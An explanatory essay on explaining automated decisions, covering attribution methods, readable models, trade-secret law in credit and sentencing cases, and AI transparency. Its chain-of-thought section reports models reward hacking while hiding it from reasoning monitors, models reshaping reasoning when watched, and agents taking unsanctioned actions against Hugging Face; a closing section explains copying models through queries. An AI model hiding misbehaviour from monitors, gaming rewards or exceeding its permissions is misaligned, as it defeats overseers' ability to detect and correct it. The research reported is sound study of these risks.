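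People draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that the values could not establish this conclusion for a flexible model, though the conclusion may still be true.

In a linear model like the small spam filter, the sign of each weight shows whether raising that input raises or lowers the score. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether a higher income would help can raise the income in her file and look at the new score. Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have produced a different decision, are also based on this approach.

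### Finding the shortest reason

A different kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, does distinguish the two banks. It is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. The missed payment alone is a sufficient reason for refusal at the "A or B" bank, but at the "A and B" bank a sufficient reason must include both marks. Short sufficient reasons are the most informative, since the complete application is always a sufficient reason for the decision.

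The spam filter shows how to find the shortest reason for a decision. The email "Click here, winner, for your free ticket" scored 6.0 against a threshold of 3.0. Knowing that it contains "winner" and "free" and does not contain "meeting" is enough to guarantee a score above the threshold. Even if "click" were absent and "invoice" present, the score would be 2.5 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.5. No two facts are enough. In a linear model, a program can find the shortest reason simply by ranking the facts by how far each could move the score, then adding them to a list in that order until the remaining facts can't reverse the decision.

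This shortcut fails when the effect of one fact depends on others. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer several such questions for different types of model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means every known method can take exponentially longer as the model grows.

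| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| How many applicants with these facts get a yes? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

Decision diagrams are a more general form of decision tree, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that the shortest reason is also hard to find for ordinary trees. For a neural network, both searching the possible sets of facts and checking each one are hard. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are more than a billion sets to consider, and checking a set of ten facts could mean running the model on each of the million or so ways to fill in the other 20. Even if every check were instant, there would be no known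 fast way to search the sets.

These results also describe the worst case. With 15 variables, a bank could try every combination in minutes, and it may not need the shortest reason. The path an applicant takes through a decision tree is already a sufficient reason, although some of its questions may be unnecessary. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that ease of computation is the right measure of how well people understand a model, but their results support the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees, for a reason unrelated to the reader's skill.

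### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still give a reason that depends on chance. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers:

| Marks against the borrower | Borrowers | Failed to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and recent move | 200 | 150 |
| Missed payment only | 50 | 25 |
| Recent move only | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 700 | 50 |

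The bank could refuse everyone with a missed payment, everyone who has recently moved, everyone with both marks or everyone with either. Each rule misjudges exactly 150 of the 1,000 borrowers, so all four are 85% accurate. All four also refuse the woman who has both marks, but for different reasons:

| Rule | Credit for missed payment | Credit for recent move | What would have got her the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
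| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | No missed payment |
| Recent move | 0 | 1 | No recent move |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | Removing either mark |
| Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | Removing both marks |

Equally good models can rely on different variables, which researchers call model multiplicity. It tends to arise when input variables carry overlapping information, as they often do in credit files. Random starting values or the removal of a few records may then determine which model training produces. If a bank's letter refusing a loan names a missed payment as the reason, it would be accurate about the bank's current model, but the bank could have used an equally good one in which the missed payment did not matter.

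Multiplicity matters even more for people with only one of the marks. The choice among the four rules decides whether they get a loan, and the bank can't use the accuracy figures to make that choice. If several models are equally accurate, the bank can instead choose the one that treats groups of applicants most evenly or the one that is easiest to read.

### The case for models simple enough to read

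Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist whose group built the readable stroke model, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. In a 2019 article she argued that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin recommends using a model people can read from the start, so that the explanation is the actual calculation.

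She also argues from multiplicity. Where many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Her best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker keeps the formula secret. Anyone can see that the list uses age and sex, and can argue about whether it should.

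Readable models have also performed about as well as opaque ones in studies of credit and medicine. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain an opaque model of loan repayment, and Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up readable curves, one for each variable or pair of variables. It did slightly better than a large collection of decision trees. The curves also showed that the model made a dangerous error by treating asthma as lowering a patient's risk. It did so because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care.

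These cases show that a model can be readable with almost no loss of accuracy when its inputs are a few dozen named facts. They don't show that this is always so, because researchers who favour readable models chose many of the examples and put a lot of expert work into them. De Laat's account of developers who abandoned single trees for collections of hundreds shows that the less readable models were often more accurate. A small loss of accuracy can also matter. For a lender with a million applicants, one percentage point means 10,000 more mistakes.

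People can also miss faults in a model they can read. In the experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, people who saw the exact rule were worse at noticing that it was faulty. Rudin's proposal helps most when someone with training and authority examines the rule before the bank uses it.

The proposal is much less useful for images, speech and ordinary language. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show similar parts of training photos as the reason for a label, but a neural network still determines which parts count as similar.

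### Asking a language model how it did something

Unlike a credit model, a language model can describe its own workings in fluent prose. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares one such description with the mechanism itself by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel routes, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

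When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

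The tracing is approximate because it replaces part of the network with learned internal features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the addition example is among the clearer results, and it shows why a sensible explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct.

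A self-description could also be true by coincidence. A model may describe itself as unbiased because it learned that AI models say this, whether or not it is. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves "introspection" for self-descriptions that match the model's behaviour and have the same causes as that behaviour. It compares two versions of a model, only one of which has self-descriptions that match its behaviour, and proposes a test of whether the same internal parts drive both the description and the behaviour. The test requires access to the network's internals, so the person receiving the explanation could not run it.

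The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Barez and colleagues report that models may contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, and that they tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question contains. An applicant who asked a language model whether her neighbourhood had counted against her might get a yes only because her question suggested it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

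Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the written reasoning becomes input to the model and can affect its answer. But the answer may not depend on it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

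A model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt and then write a justification. To detect this, researchers add a cue that shifts the answer, such as a hint about which option is correct, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Or the model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect what it computes. Researchers test for this by changing or removing parts of the reasoning and checking whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the words say. A model could also encode hidden information in its choice or order of words. If so, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model do worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports results from a full set of such tests.

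Training can make written reasoning less faithful without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought reward hacking was declining.

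Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a likely cause, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

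Written reasoning has become less dependable in the newest frontier models for other reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that the reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones. Davies and Bearman caution that the companies use different tests, so these findings can't be used as a ranking.

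Some models can deliberately reshape what they write when they know someone is monitoring it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at this than its predecessors, and Anthropic reports a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model would probably need this ability to conceal something deliberately, but it may never use it that way, so the ability alone doesn't make the model's reasoning unfaithful.

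Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This offers limited reassurance. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Written reasoning that is not completely faithful can still be useful for monitoring, because a monitor only needs the text to contain a warning sign. Davies and Bearman discuss a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time.

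## Trade secrets when an automated decision affects a person

Many credit scores come from models simple enough to explain, but the companies that calculate them may still refuse to do so, usually on the legal ground that the method is a trade secret. Trade secret claims have also kept explanations from teachers, prisoners and people on trial for murder, and courts have disagreed about how far these claims should reach.

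### What the law counts as a trade secret

The EU's definition of a trade secret comes from Directive 2016/943 and was at issue in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the refused phone contract. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of components can qualify even if each one is familiar.

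The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Most states have nearly the same rule.

Courts decide such claims on the facts, but the parts of a scoring system clearly differ in how well they fit these tests:

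| Part | Is it secret? | Who would profit from knowing it? | Likely strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables | Familiar ones, such as arrears, are not; an unusual variable or the complete list may be | Rivals who have overlooked a useful variable | Weak for single familiar variables, stronger for the list |
| Weights | Usually | Rivals, who could copy the model without paying to develop it | Strong |
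| Threshold | Yes, though decisions reveal roughly where it lies | Applicants close to it, and rivals curious about the lender's appetite for risk | Moderate |
| Validation results | Yes, unless the company has used them in its marketing | Rivals who could advertise a lower error rate | Moderate under the definition, hard to justify on other grounds |

A company can disclose part of how its system works without disclosing all of it. FICO tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of its standard credit score and amounts owed about 30%, but it keeps the formula secret.

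The bottom row shows that the purpose of a secret has little bearing on whether it meets either definition. A high error rate can have commercial value as a secret, because buyers who knew of it would go elsewhere. Neither definition has an exception for information that is valuable only because it is embarrassing. Other rules determine whether the company must still disclose the information to a court, a regulator or an applicant.

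Trade secret law also does not protect a company against people who work out the secret themselves, and it generally allows them to take apart a product they have lawfully obtained. If the small spam filter reported its score with each verdict, someone could learn all five weights by sending it five one-word emails. A lender that answers only yes or no reveals much less per query.

Companies could patent a scoring method instead, but the application has to describe the invention, and the patent office publishes it. Patent protection ends after 20 years, whereas a secret lasts as long as the company can keep it. Patents on software are also uncertain. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable, and European law excludes mathematical methods as such. Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce, because a lender can't easily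 tell what a rival's servers are calculating. Secrecy needs no application and covers each new version of a model from the day it exists. Developers of large general models also rely on secrecy, for similar reasons.

### Loomis and the secret sentencing score

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Cynthia Rudin's readable rule list later matched in accuracy. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

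Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how COMPAS weighted the answers. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not see the calculation and so could not challenge its accuracy.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in 2016. It reasoned that he could check and correct the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records of his offences. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from relying on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings in any report that contains a score. One warning is that the company keeps secret how it calculates the scores, and another is that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined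 to hear the case in 2017.

The court's reasoning does not account for the difference between checking the inputs and checking the result. Someone who knows that an email contained "free" still does not know whether the word added 2.0 to the score or 20. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, had this problem when a parole board denied him release in 2016. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the weights were secret.

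Warnings may not help much either. A judge who learns that a score could be unreliable still cannot tell whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant. In a separate opinion in *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked. The court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, then questioned both sides' lawyers about the tool with little success.

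### Cases in which secrecy gave way

Houston's school district used a statistical model to rate its teachers by their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS, the company that ran the model, kept the calculations secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The court did not order SAS to reveal anything, reasoning that if a public agency bases such decisions on a secret method, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

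This solution lets a company keep its formula secret but bars a public body from buying a formula that prevents the body from giving people a fair hearing. It therefore avoids the dispute over property rights. It works less well against a private lender, because the US Constitution's due process clauses do not bind private lenders.

Also in 2017, a Kansas appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to see his complete risk assessment, including the questions and answers, before a judge relied on it to set the conditions of his probation. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, defence lawyers went further and asked for a program's source code, about 170,000 lines. The program, TrueAllele, estimates how likely it is that a mixed sample contains a particular person's DNA, and its results were part of the evidence against Corey Pickett. The developer replied that the code was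 a trade secret and that published validation studies had shown that the program worked.

In 2021 the appeals court ordered the developer to give the defence access under a protective order, which forbids the recipients to use or pass on what they see. It held that independent scrutiny of the code was necessary to decide whether the program correctly implemented the science behind it. Experience with another DNA program supports this. After a federal judge gave the defence access to software written by New York City's medical examiner, an expert found a function that discarded some of the data without alerting the user. The laboratory stood by its results, but outside experts could not have assessed the function without knowing it existed.

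Defendants in these cases were right to ask for source code because programmers had written the method into it. A defendant facing a learned model would also need the weights and a way to run the model on altered inputs.

### Whether criminal courts should recognise a privilege

A privilege is a right to withhold evidence even when it is relevant. In *People v. Chubbs*, a murder case, a California appeals court in 2015 allowed TrueAllele's developer to withhold the code under the state's trade secret privilege. The privilege does not apply where secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, but the court held that the defence had not shown a sufficient need for the code.

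Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's work, and a criminal defendant is not a competitor. Courts in civil cases routinely order competitors to disclose their secrets to each other under protective orders. It would be strange to give a company's secrets more protection from a defendant than from a competitor.

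Wexler also objects that, to overcome a privilege, a defence lawyer has to show that the hidden material is needed, often in some detail, before seeing it. An error that nobody suspects would therefore stay hidden. Abolishing the privilege would not entitle every defendant to every file, because a judge could still refuse irrelevant or overly burdensome requests during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

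People who want to keep the privilege worry that disclosing code will lead to leaks and discourage investment. An expert who has read the code cannot forget it, and the few people qualified to read it may also work for rival developers. A company that expects to fight over its code in every trial might stop selling to police laboratories, and innocent suspects could lose a tool that would clear them. Supporters also argue that testing a program on samples with known answers is a better way to judge its reliability than reading its code.

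The last argument is the strongest, since reading code is slow and does not by itself yield an error rate. But tests cover the conditions that the testers chose, and the sample in a particular case may be unlike any of them. The fear of leaks justifies strict conditions on access, such as barring experts who work for competitors, but not refusing access to everyone. The argument that developers would leave the market depends on how many would do so, and it usually rests on prediction rather than evidence.

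In 2019, Idaho adopted a version of Wexler's position for the scoring tools that courts use to decide whether to release people before trial. The state bars anyone who builds or uses these tools from invoking trade secrets to block discovery in a criminal case.

### US evidence rules in 2026

No federal evidence rule specifically addresses AI output. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, worries about witnesses who merely "pressed the button", such as someone who runs a facial recognition search without knowing how the system works. It therefore proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the same reliability test to AI output when no expert testifies.

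Lawyers and judges disagreed about whether the rule was needed. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that prosecutors already use AI evidence without experts. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. In May 2026 the committee revised its draft but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not then take effect for more than three years.

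The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needed the rule at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. State rule-makers have not agreed on a solution either, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin looks for a solution in the hearsay rules, which restrict second-hand statements. The committee thinks those rules probably do not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

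The revised draft would still allow trade secrets, but they would make it harder for a party to use the evidence. Under the committee's explanatory note, a judge would consider whether the other side and independent evaluators can access the system, for example through research licences. The judge would also consider whether the other side has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose.

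If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving a low error rate, for instance with validation studies. A developer that wanted courts to accept its product would then find it hard to keep its validation results secret.

Even if the federal courts adopted this rule, it would not help someone in Loomis's position, because Wisconsin has its own evidence rules and the federal rules mostly do not apply at sentencing. For now, a US defendant's access to a secret system depends largely on the state, the judge and the stage of the case.

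### The refused phone contract

European law instead starts from the affected person's right to an explanation. The customer in the Austrian case, called CK in the court papers, wanted to take out or extend a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

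Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her a score and explained that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a court ruled that this disclosure did not comply with the GDPR. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

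She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data behind each factor (such as her date of birth and address), the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are treated as the same. To let her check this information, the agency was also to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

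The agency had disclosed a score to CK that showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. This discrepancy was a good reason to want the assessment checked. The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

The CJEU reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest certain automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons. CK therefore had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced in her case. However complex the calculation was, the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, including why the real assessment differed from the score it had shown her.

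The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A company therefore cannot meet its duty by sending people a page of mathematics, and in most cases it does not have to publish its formula. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This also avoids the worst problems of working out how much each variable contributed.

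Such an answer reveals little of the secret. If the agency told CK that she would have passed at her previous address, a rival would learn one fact about the model. But a rival that pooled thousands of such answers could learn much more, so the conflict is still real for a credit agency.

If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, though it should not refuse the person all information. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case and a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

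### What the ruling left open

The CJEU told authorities to apply the principle of proportionality but gave them little guidance on how. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that it is unclear how much a company must disclose and what safeguards will protect it, and that national authorities may decide differently. It adds that this uncertainty may deter companies from claiming trade secrets at all. The concern about safeguards is easy to overstate because the GDPR already binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

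CK's role in the weighing is less certain. The Viennese court asked what rights she must have if only the authority sees the secret material, but received no specific answer. The trade secrets directive allows courts to limit who sees secret documents in disputes over stolen secrets, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must have access. The ruling does not extend that guarantee to someone seeking an explanation. CK may have to argue for disclosure without knowing what she is asking for, as a defence lawyer does when trying to overcome a privilege.

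The person affected may also be unable to tell whether the company's explanation is true. The CJEU confirmed that she can check her personal data, but it did not give her a right to everything she would need to verify the calculation. An authority that compares the explanation with the actual model is much more likely than she is to notice if the explanation is false.

The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) welcomed the ruling as a first step but said that consumers still cannot get the agencies' methods directly. This is true of disputed secrets, but the company must give consumers the explanation itself without going through an authority.

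The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), began applying the ruling at once. In a letter to the trade association for financial services on 11 March 2025, it warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that each explanation must address the individual's own case. It added that companies could be fined for failing to explain or cooperate. On the day of the ruling, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had invoked trade secrets to avoid explaining how it set a mortgage rate.

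### Three rights to an explanation

The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A bank whose staff genuinely reconsider each score may still fall outside the rule. Two newer laws cover some of these cases:

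| Law | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, including the logic and risks, and a review by a human |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with serious effects | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

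EU countries had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive's rules from 20 November 2026. For loans, these rules are broader than the GDPR's because they apply even when the assessment is only partly automated.

The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part, and it extends beyond credit to areas such as hiring and education. People can claim it from whoever used the system, such as the bank, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A bank that bought its model would have to get enough information from the supplier to explain its decisions.

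It is unclear whether people can already use this right. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those rules, so an applicant could argue that it took effect in August 2026. A bank could reply that no such system is legally high-risk until the classification applies. The bank's reading would leave the right with nothing to apply to for 16 months, which is awkward but consistent with the decision to give companies more time. CMS reported in March 2025 that a national court had referred questions about Article 86 to the CJEU.

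### Secrecy from regulators as well as rivals

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale objected more broadly that the secrecy companies defend as protection against rivals also hides their conduct from regulators, journalists and the people they judge. An outsider cannot tell whether a lender is guarding a clever method or an illegal one. The lender also collects more and more information about its customers, who learn almost nothing about it.

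The Austrian case fits this description well. CK was not a competitor, and the secrecy concealed a contradiction between two assessments of her, which no one had to explain until after years of litigation. However, she got an order from the data protection authority near the start. The agency's claim to secrecy delayed enforcement of that order but did not defeat it in law.

Trade secret law does not generally exempt companies from regulation. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and the EU's trade secrets directive leaves existing data protection rights intact. The shield Pasquale describes comes mostly from how enforcement works in practice. A regulator has to suspect something before it asks for the files, and it often relies on complaints from people who cannot see enough to know they have grounds to complain.

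Governments may also withhold the information they obtain. US freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to claim by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A public agency that knows how its scoring system works may therefore refuse to tell a reporter.

A company worried only about rivals can show its model to a regulator in confidence, so its willingness to do this is a partial test of its motives. It might still fear leaks, or that officials will later take jobs with competitors. But if it resists even with strong safeguards against both, rivals are probably not its main worry.

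## What developers of large AI models withhold, and why

The companies that build the largest AI models cite competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long reports on what their new models can do and how they tested the models for dangers. The reports contain much less about the data, computing power and design choices used to build them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

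Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tracked what AI developers disclose since 2023 with an index of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question, such as how much computing power the final training run took, and a company gets one point for a sufficient public answer. Of these questions, 34 are about what went into the model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use after release. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

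The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The table shows the share of points some companies earned on selected topics, along with the average for all 13 companies.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
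| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing power and energy | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 44% | 100% | 26% |
| Architecture, size and origins of the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

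Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks and safeguards but disclosed almost nothing about data or computing power. Most companies only listed their safeguards. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well their safeguards work, and no company published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers also keep the details of their misuse filters secret, mainly so that people can't evade them.

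The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition. The 17-point drop can't measure how much secrecy increased, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions and many of the others became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a description of its model's abilities as vague as "text generation".

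There are signs that developers are withholding more than before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had reported in 2024.

The total score is a crude measure because developers earn as much credit for disclosing a list of recent changes to the model as for disclosing the size of the training data. The breakdown by topic is more informative, though it covers models from the first half of 2025.

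IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. However, IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a company with a far more expensive model has more to lose from being copied. Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data, and that disclosing risks can expose them to liability.

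### How a model's answers reveal the model

A rival may not need the files to copy a model. Many credit models are logistic models, which turn a weighted sum of d input variables into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Someone who submits an invented application knows the x's and gets p from the model. The only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Each exact score gives one linear equation, so d + 1 scores are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided no application merely repeats information from the others.

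Suppose a bank's model looks at only two facts, a missed payment and a recent move, and returns the risk that a borrower will not repay. Three invented applicants reveal everything:

| Invented applicant | Risk returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 10% | −2.20 | b = −2.20 |
| Missed payment only | 25% | −1.10 | Weight of missed payment = 1.10 |
| Recent move only | 20% | −1.39 | Weight of recent move = 0.81 |

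The rival can now predict the score of an applicant with both marks without asking the bank. The sum is −2.20 + 1.10 + 0.81 = −0.29, which corresponds to a risk of 43%. Copying a model with 30 variables would take 31 applications.

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that models on commercial services can be copied by querying them. They used 650 queries to copy a logistic model for recognising handwritten digits, hosted by Amazon, in just over a minute. Rounding the scores a service returns, or returning only yes or no, slows copying but does not rule it out.

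Explanations make a model faster to copy. If the bank also states how strongly each variable affects the log-odds on the left of the second equation, it is listing the weights, so one explained score reveals the whole model. Smitha Milli and colleagues extended this to small neural networks in 2018. They proved that the number of such explanations needed to copy a network with one hidden layer depends on the number of neurons, not the number of input variables. In their experiments, copying a model from explanations took orders of magnitude fewer queries than from predictions. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues found in 2020 that counterfactual explanations, the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested for the refused phone customer, also let an attacker make a close copy with few queries.

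Credit agencies have reason to worry about others copying their models, but not about the single explanation an applicant gets about her own file. A lender can also limit how many applications one party may submit.

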